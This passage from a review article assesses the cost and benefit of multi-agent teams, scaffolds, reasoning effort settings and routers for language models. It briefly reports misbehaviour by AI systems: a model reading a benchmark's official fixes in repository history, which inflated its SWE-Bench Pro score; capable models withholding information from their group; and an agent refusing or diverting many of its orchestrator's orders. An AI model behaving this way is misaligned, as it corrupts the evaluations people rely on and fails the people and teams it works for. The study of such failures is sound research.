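Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, looked for the same threshold in 235 results from four studies. Besides the one by Kim and colleagues, these were by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), Tran and Kiela (2026), and Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026). The table shows the average difference between a team and one agent, in percentage points:

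| Study | Single agent below 45% | Single agent at 45% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | +5.6 | −13.9 |
| Choi and colleagues | +11.2 | +3.4 |
| Tran and Kiela | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | −0.3 | −1.1 |

Only the results from Kim and colleagues change from a gain to a loss at 45% single-agent accuracy. Teams do worse relative to a single agent above that threshold in all four studies, but by a point or less in two of them, and the study by Choi and colleagues has only two results below 45%. In a regression across the four studies, the gain from using a team barely changed with single-agent accuracy on either side of the threshold. This is evidence against a universal threshold at 45%, but not against one that holds for certain tasks.

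The formula for the saturation threshold, p = r / (r + h), gives a crossing at 45% only if the break rate h is about 1.2 times the repair rate r. A team would then be slightly more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not have these rates for the systems that Kim and colleagues tested, so this is a possible explanation and not evidence for the threshold.

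### Agents that serve customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service. In τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company and must follow the company's written policy. The score depends mainly on whether the database or the customer's device ends up in the right state.

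Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralized team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The team passed the researchers' checks for mechanical faults, such as cut-off messages, in 13 combinations of model and company. The single agent did better in 12 of these and tied in the other.

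The rule makes its most distinctive prediction below 45%, where a team should help. Only two combinations were clearly in that range, and the team lost in both. They are the first two rows here:

| | One agent | Team | Change with no token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | −10.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | +0.7 points |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +1.3 points |
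| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | not tested |

The airline result was the tie, but the team gained 10.0 points there when a different model played the customer. This was the only clear gain in the study, and it could easily be luck because it was one comparison among many.

A limit on output tokens explains much of the team's losses elsewhere. Yang and Shi set it high enough that no single-agent conversation in their calibration runs would have reached it, but 666 of the team's 1,950 conversations did. Those conversations account for 74% of the average loss. Without the limit, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched one agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The largest losses came from strong models, but Yang and Shi did not test those models without the limit.

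Yang and Shi also tried to measure whether teams lose more as models get stronger. This is hard because luck in the single agent's score affects both how strong the model looks and how much the team appears to help. An agent with a true success rate of 45% will often score 11 points too high or too low on 20 tasks. If it scores too low, the model looks weaker than it is and the team looks more helpful.

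Suppose λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences, and β is the true change in the team's gain for each point of capability. Yang and Shi proved that a simple regression then gives a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ).

If a fifth of the variation is luck, the slope will be −0.2 even when capability has no effect. To avoid this bias, the study measured each model's capability by its scores at the other two companies. The slope was then −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68. Because this interval includes zero, the study can't show whether the loss grows with capability, but it does contradict the predicted benefit for weak models, at least for this team.

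Their simulations also suggest that the rule's earlier success was partly luck. Even when teams did help less as capability rose, a validation as small as the one by Kim and colleagues matched the rule in 15 of 16 cases only 4% of the time.

### Teams and repeated attempts

A team of agents makes many calls to a model, so comparing it with a single attempt is unfair. A fairer comparison is with the most common answer from several attempts by the same model. Choi and colleagues tested all three. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others' messages, 74.7%. The gain therefore came from making five attempts, and the discussion reduced it.

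Many reported gains from teams disappear in this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt and results for repeated attempts were also available. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the repeated attempts. Across 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and scored higher in 26%. These figures come from a hand-picked set of studies, most of them sceptical audits, so they don't estimate how often teams help in general.

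In a new experiment in the same paper, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. They scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent attempts scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but debate clearly made unanimous errors more common. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among independent attempts.

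### Different scaffolds around the same model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides evidence that strong models can still benefit from a scaffold. Starace preregistered the prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The study tested five models on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was a simple ReAct loop. Another had the model write a plan and then carry it out in a fresh prompt. The most elaborate used three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

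The prediction failed at Level 2, the harder of the two levels. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. It was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

A software fault crashed some attempts, mostly those by Anthropic models in the planning scaffolds. When Starace excluded those attempts instead of counting them as wrong, the gap widened to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Counting crashes as failures understates the planning scaffolds' performance, but excluding them could overstate it if longer, harder attempts crashed more often. The true gap for Opus may therefore lie between 14 and 28 points.

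On the easier questions, the gap for Opus was only 3 points when crashed attempts were excluded. Whether a model lacks an ability depends on the task as well as the model. A planner may be unnecessary for questions that were once hard for a model but still help with the harder ones people now give it. The argument that scaffolds become obsolete is therefore more convincing for a fixed set of tasks than for the tasks people will give the next model.

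Two details of the study weaken this evidence. Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied thinking that the models would normally have done themselves. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the others had. For Sonnet and Opus, ReAct was the scaffold that fell clearly behind at Level 2, so the difference in tools may explain part of the gap.

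The study also had no condition without a scaffold, so it does not show that any of the three beats a direct answer. It does show that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal.

#### Fit between model and scaffold

The best scaffold depended more on the model's family than on its strength. At Level 2, the three-role scaffold beat ReAct for the Anthropic models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Gemini did best with a scaffold that had it plan first and then carry out the plan, and this combination was the most accurate at Level 2 and the cheapest at both levels.

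Model families also differ in how well they work in mixed teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that a weak Anthropic orchestrator directing strong agents scored 42%, while a team of only strong Anthropic models scored 32%. Mixing strong and weak models in centralized teams lowered scores for the OpenAI and Google families. The cause is unknown, and it is hard to predict which team or scaffold will suit a model. In METR's tests, even the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models did no better than METR's default scaffolds.

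### What hand-offs lose

When one agent hands work to another, it has to compress its context into a message. It may leave out a detail that seemed unimportant, and the receiving agent can't request that detail without some sign that it exists. The risk of losing a necessary detail grows with the number of details the answer depends on, just as the risk of error grows with the number of steps in a chain of reasoning.

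Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured this loss in a task where five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The model, again Llama 3.1 8B, shared 62.6% of these private details. All ten were shared in 6.0% of cases, compared with the 0.9% expected if omissions were independent.

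The effect on accuracy was severe:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Same debate, with messages about unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Vote among 30 calls with partial evidence and no messages | 1.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Discussion did much better than voting without discussion, but far worse than giving one agent all the information. The messages also reinforced the shared mistake. When all five agents had chosen the wrong candidate, an agent changed its choice 4.4% of the time after reading real messages and 63.0% of the time after reading unrelated ones.

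This result comes from one small, older model on an artificial task, but the problem also appears in other models. In a similar test of 15 models by Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites, groups with divided information scored 30.1%, while a single agent with all the information scored 80.7%.

Instructions can also fail when one agent passes them to another. In the customer-service study, the orchestrator ordered changes to the database without seeing the definitions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only 25% of 2,744 orders exactly as written. It refused or diverted 41%, and another 13% named a tool that did not exist. When Yang and Shi let the orchestrator see the definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through unchanged. The orchestrator might have lost by less in the main experiment if it had seen them, but Yang and Shi did not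 repeat that experiment.

The team also did not prevent the errors that might have justified using it. Wrongful changes to the database fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, but that difference could be chance. Cases where the agents failed to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

#### Strong models as teammates

The argument that scaffolds become obsolete assumes that stronger models acquire the abilities a scaffold used to supply, but cooperation may be an exception. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker o3-mini were both instructed to maximize their group's revenue. Groups of o3 reached only 17% of the best possible joint result, while groups of o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

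*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do worse when collaborating, and that letting the stronger agent start helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on programming did worse than one alone.

These results favor using one agent, but suggest that teams of strong models may still need structure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped models that had been withholding information.

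### When dividing the work pays

Dividing a job leaves each agent less room to think. Suppose K agents work for T rounds on a total budget of B tokens, each call needs c tokens of instructions, and each agent reads every message from the earlier rounds. If the average message has m tokens, each call has

B/(KT) − c − K(T − 1)m/2

tokens left for thinking, according to a formula in *PACE*. Take a budget of 4,800 tokens, with made-up lengths of 200 tokens for the instructions and 100 for a message. One agent making one call has 4,600 tokens for thinking. Three agents working for two rounds have 450 per call, or 2,700 in total. A third round reduces this to about 33 per call, and five agents working for three rounds would exceed the budget before doing any thinking.

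Dividing a task among agents therefore helps only if the benefit outweighs the overhead of coordination. This is most likely when the parts are large, can be done independently and produce results that fit in a short message. In the financial analyses, for example, one agent could study the filings without waiting for another to finish the news. In PlanCraft, however, each step depended on the previous one, and the whole task took only a few turns.

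Teams can also gain from information that a single agent can't have, from models that make different errors, or from a reliable outside check. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats these gains as possibilities that still need testing. When all the agents read the same prompt, their messages can't add information about the answer, though writing them still lets the models do more computation.

An outside check, such as a program's tests, helps if it blocks enough harmful changes. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time before a discussion, and the discussion is as likely to change a given wrong answer to a right one as the reverse. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so we should expect four harmful changes for every good one. If the check accepts 90% of the good changes, it has to accept fewer than 22.5% of the harmful ones for accuracy to rise.

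A single agent could use the same check, so in a fair comparison both the single agent and the team would have it. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that a team of agents with tools built by experts scored 96.5% on a benchmark called SMFR, while automatically designed teams scored between 20.2% and 63.0%. A vote among five attempts by one agent without the experts' tools scored 57.0%. These results show that the whole system was effective, but not that it needed more than one agent.

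A team of agents that is no more accurate than a single agent may still finish sooner, because its agents can work in parallel. None of the nine studies in *PACE* controlled for time, so they can't show how much time a team would save.

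## Choosing how much reasoning and structure to use

The rule that weighs a tool call's expected gain against its cost also applies to reasoning and extra agents, once it includes the time a user spends waiting. Let ΔA be the gain in accuracy, v the value of turning a wrong answer into a right one, ΔC the extra cost of tokens and tool calls, ΔT the extra waiting time, and w the value of each second of it. Added structure is worthwhile if

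v × ΔA > ΔC + w × ΔT.

Dividing the right-hand side by ΔA gives the cost of each additional right answer, which a developer can compare with v.

### The cost of one more right answer

Suppose a direct answer takes 50 output tokens, an answer with reasoning takes 2,000, and output costs $10 per million tokens. Reasoning then adds 1,950 tokens, or $0.0195, per question. If it raises accuracy by half a percentage point, it adds one correct answer per 200 questions, so each additional correct answer costs $3.90. If it raises accuracy by 30 points, each one costs $0.065.

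The user's waiting time can cost much more than the tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values that time at $33.54 an hour, the mean US wage. If the model in the example writes 100 tokens per second, reasoning adds 19.5 seconds, worth about $0.18.

| Gain in accuracy | Cost per additional right answer, tokens only | With waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3.90 | $40.24 |
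| 5 points | $0.39 | $4.02 |
| 30 points | $0.065 | $0.67 |

Sun and colleagues estimate that waiting makes up 58–98% of the total cost of the agent runs they compared. The estimate assumes the user does nothing else while waiting. For a job that runs overnight, w is close to zero and the first column of costs applies.

### One effort setting for everything

The simplest policy is to use the same reasoning effort for every question. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at several settings. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on science questions, competition mathematics and command-line tasks:

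| | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

On the two question sets, most of the gain came between "none" and "low". The experiment let the models write out their working in the visible reply even at "none", so those scores don't measure direct answers. The visible working may be why Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on AIME at "none" (79.7%) than at "low" (72.3%).

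Higher settings also cost more on tasks that didn't need them. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sol solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort, and the largest ratio for any model and benchmark was 42. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On one set of agent tasks, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task at "none" and 5.4 at "low", so "none" cost 4.6 times as much.

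When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, and a separate check with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The result is a reason not to use the highest setting on these tasks, but it isn't evidence that extra reasoning made them harder.

A large increase in tokens can still be worthwhile if each success is valuable. According to *Exstill*, raising GLM-5.3's effort from high to maximum increased the share of tasks it solved in its developer's coding benchmark from 31.4% to 34.5%, and increased token use from about 50,000 to about 75,000 per task. At $10 per million tokens, each additional solved task would cost about $8, which is cheap if it saves a programmer an hour.

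A setting that works well for one model may not suit another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that some providers offer a token budget while others offer a named level or an on-off switch, and that the computation behind these settings isn't comparable. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic problems at low effort as at high effort.

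### Sorting questions by difficulty

A classifier can sort questions by difficulty so that only the hard ones go to a reasoning mode. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen3 models with a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones. The combined score is high only if a model does well on both. On the easy set, a correct answer earns less credit the more thinking tokens the model uses, and none at 1,000 tokens.

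| | Easy, accuracy | Easy, thinking tokens | Hard, accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never think | 94.5% | 0 | 13.7% | 23.7 |
| Always think | 97.0% | 1,544 | 45.9% | 24.3 |
| Classifier chooses | 95.9% | 876 | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| Perfect sorting | 94.5% | 0 | 45.9% | 61.2 |

The classifier nearly doubled the combined score, but it used more than half of the usual thinking tokens on easy questions and lost 4.2 points on hard ones. Questions in ordinary use are probably harder to sort, because the researchers selected questions that were clearly easy or clearly needed thinking. Thinking raised accuracy on the easy set by 2.5 points. That gain doesn't justify the extra tokens under the combined score, but it might for a user who places a high value on each right answer.

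#### Real and perfect routers

Researchers have studied routing between different models more thoroughly than routing between modes of one model. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five were within 0.22 points of each other in average accuracy. One of the best simply looked up similar past questions and chose the model that had done well on them. Even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that gets the question right if there is one. Training eight routers on about ten times as much data, with larger networks and further tuning, added an average of only 1.24 points.

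*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with the best single model. The best router raised accuracy by about 4% in relative terms, or cut costs by 31.7% at equal accuracy. Several others did worse than always using the best model, including OpenRouter's commercial router, although it chose from a different set of models. Routers seem to learn which model is good at a subject more easily than which one will get a particular question right. Two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly.

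The gap to a perfect router partly reflects luck. Suppose two systems each have a 70% chance of getting any question right, independently of each other. Choosing between them in advance can't help, but a perfect router, which sees the results first, would score 91%, because both fail on only 9% of questions. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticizes earlier estimates for this kind of bias. But luck doesn't explain most of the gap that Lu and colleagues found. On one benchmark, the perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7% when they judged each model by the majority of ten attempts.

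### Answering first and escalating

A system can also produce a direct answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and reason only if that estimate is low. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested four confidence measures on seven datasets: the model's stated confidence, its judgment of whether its answer was true, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and the gap in probability between its two most likely next tokens. They used a tenth of the data to set a threshold that should lower accuracy by at most 1 point.

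This table shows the best measure for each model. The perfect gate reasons only when the direct answer is wrong.

| | Always direct | Always reason | Accuracy lost with gate | Questions reasoned about | Perfect gate, accuracy | Perfect gate, questions reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.1% | 79.9% | 0.8 points | 68% | 85.0% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 1.0 points | 74% | 87.9% | 32% |
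| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 0.7 points | 91% | 83.8% | 42% |

Confidence was useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. Qwen3-32B would have lost a point of accuracy after skipping reasoning on about 6% of questions at random, whereas the gate skipped 26%. Token savings were smaller, at 13% for gpt-oss-20b, 19% for Qwen3-32B and 7% for Qwen3-8B. The gate also used reasoning on many questions that the model had already answered correctly. These made up 27% of all questions for gpt-oss-20b and 51% for Qwen3-8B. No confidence measure was best for every model, and asking gpt-oss-20b whether its answer was true often worked worse than choosing at random.

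#### Low confidence and the value of reasoning

As with tools, reasoning does not necessarily help just because a model may be wrong without it. Suppose reasoning raises a model's chance of answering question A correctly from 40% to 45%, and question B from 70% to 95%. A gate that triggers reasoning when confidence is low would select A first, although the gain on B is five times as large. Reasoning might add little on A because the answer depends on a fact the model never learned.

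*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that the decisions with the least confident direct answers were often not the ones that reasoning corrected. Its system handles decisions with a fixed list of options and reads the model's probability for each option before the model writes anything, so its fast answers involve no written reasoning. With a strict threshold, meant to keep errors among accepted direct answers below 5%, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of 8,359 test decisions directly and got 3.9% of those wrong.

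Stopping each chain of thought once the model was confident saved more tokens. Combined with direct answers to the easiest decisions, it gave 81.6% accuracy with 72% of the usual reasoning tokens, compared with 82.7% for always reasoning in full. Answering directly could also save a lot of time, since the 4-billion-parameter version took about 0.15 seconds to answer directly and a median of 30 seconds with reasoning.

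A router that follows the cost rule has to predict the gain from reasoning, not just the chance that the direct answer is wrong. *Post-Reasoning* describes a router that learns to predict this gain by comparing the accuracy and token use of direct answers and reasoning. It chooses reasoning only when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

#### Escalating after a failed check

A system with a reliable outside check on its answers doesn't need to estimate its confidence in them. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. For four of the eight models, costs rose instead, by up to 88%.

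The method matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark, but this was bound to happen because it keeps every success from the first attempt and adds those from the second, while the comparison system had only one attempt. It also used the benchmark's own grader to check answers. A programmer may have tests that work nearly as well, but someone asking a science question has no answer key. Models that had to choose an effort level from the task description alone did not consistently beat random choices.

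### Models trained to decide

Developers can also train a model to decide whether to reason. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how AdaptThink does this with reinforcement learning. During training, the model tries problems both with and without thinking, and the reward favors skipping thinking as long as accuracy doesn't drop.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran one of the better tests of such training because they included both easy and hard questions. AdaptThink cut a 7-billion-parameter model's thinking on easy questions from 1,172 tokens to 211. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on easy questions and rose by 1.8 points on hard ones. Outside mathematics, AdaptThink reduced thinking much less. L1, which trains models to control the length of their reasoning, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard questions from 47.7% to 34.6%.

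Newer methods have better reported results, mostly in mathematics. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and thought more often on harder competition problems. *When2Think* (2026) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.0% to 56.0% with 27.9% fewer tokens. That exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to three problems.

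An agent can choose how much to reason at each step instead of once per task. In *Think Fast and Slow* (2026), a small model trained to vary its reasoning depth completed 92.5% of simulated household tasks using 1,739 tokens. Versions trained to reason at a fixed depth completed 76.5% at the shallowest depth and 86.5% at the deepest, which used 4,641 tokens.

Some models allocate their reasoning badly even when they can vary it. When *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models several questions and one shared budget, the models mostly worked through the questions in order and neglected the later ones. Stronger models may do better when they get tasks one at a time. On the interactive puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), stronger models concentrated more of their thinking on hard tasks, while weaker models thought for almost as long about easy tasks as hard ones.

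### Deadlines and unfinished reasoning

A system with a time limit can answer directly, use a low effort setting that finishes in time, or start a long chain of thought and interrupt it. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped models at set points and made them choose an answer from what they had written. Qwen3-14B scored as follows on 500 MMLU-Pro questions:

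| Reasoning limit | None | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | No early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.4% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 76.8% |

Unfinished reasoning was better than none. Its content mattered, since replacing it with text about a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. At 100 tokens per second, a five-second deadline would allow about 500 tokens, enough for a gain of nearly 10 points.

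Lower effort can work better under a tight token limit. For two gpt-oss models, answers from completed low- or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort reasoning had already finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent. High effort could still be more accurate if it had enough tokens to finish.

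Telling a model its token limit is a poor substitute for choosing the right setting. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B limits ranging from 512 to 16,384 tokens, but its median reasoning length on MMLU-Pro stayed between 881 and 929 tokens. Asking it to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) found that interrupted reasoning could be much worse than none. They measured how many tokens models used on competition mathematics for each type of prompt, then limited them to a fraction of that number. At half the usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a chain of thought and 53% when told not to reason. At a tenth of the usual length, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with a chain of thought and 67% when told not to reason. Grok 4.1 was the exception, still scoring 83% with a tenth of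 its usual chain of thought.

Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads models. A simpler explanation is that some replies ended before reaching an answer. Unlike Carlon and colleagues, they describe no separate step that stops the reasoning and asks for an answer. Their no-reasoning scores are also a doubtful measure of direct answering, because they relied only on a system prompt to prevent reasoning. DeepSeek's score in that condition rose from 47% to 53% with a higher token limit, which suggests that its replies contained more than an answer.

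A system with a deadline should therefore reserve enough tokens for the final answer and request it explicitly when time runs out.

### Testing a scaffold one part at a time

A developer can use the cost rule to decide which parts of a scaffold to keep. The test should start with direct answers to new questions typical of the intended use, with any unrequested reasoning either prevented or measured. The developer then adds one component at a time and records how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. This table shows a made-up test with 1,000 questions:

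| Added component | Corrected | Made wrong | Total right | Extra cost per question | Cost per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answers) | – | – | 780 | – | – |
| Short reasoning | 110 | 20 | 870 | $0.02 | $0.22 |
| Search tool | 45 | 35 | 880 | $0.03 | $3.00 |
| Reviewing agent | 15 | 27 | 868 | $0.04 | no gain |

If a right answer is worth $1, only the short reasoning is worth keeping. The random error in each net change is roughly the square root of the number of answers that changed in either direction. Reasoning gains 90 answers, with an error of about 11. Search gains 10, with an error of about 9, so its true gain could easily be zero.

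The search tool is still worth investigating because it corrected 45 answers. If the developer could limit searches to questions that need them, the gain might be much larger than 10. But some of those corrections may be due to chance, which the developer can check by running the no-search version twice.

As with teams of agents, each component should also be compared with an alternative, such as a second attempt or a higher effort setting, that has the same budget and outside checks. If people will be waiting for the answer, the comparison should match time as well as tokens.

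The order of testing can hide a component's value, since a planner that helps a model without reasoning may look useless once reasoning is on. After building up the scaffold, the developer should therefore also test the full version with each part removed in turn. The results may not carry over to the next model. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyze data, turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.4 more than adding other agents at about the same cost. More reasoning made no clear difference for GPT-5.5, which often answered without looking at the data. Only the multi-agent scaffold corrected this.

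Finally, the developer should read some of the runs to see where a gain comes from. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high effort. But the model had read the official fix in the project's stored history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed that history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. With only 44 tasks, the comparison could have missed a modest real benefit, but the original 16-point gain was clearly not a safe reason to pay for higher effort.
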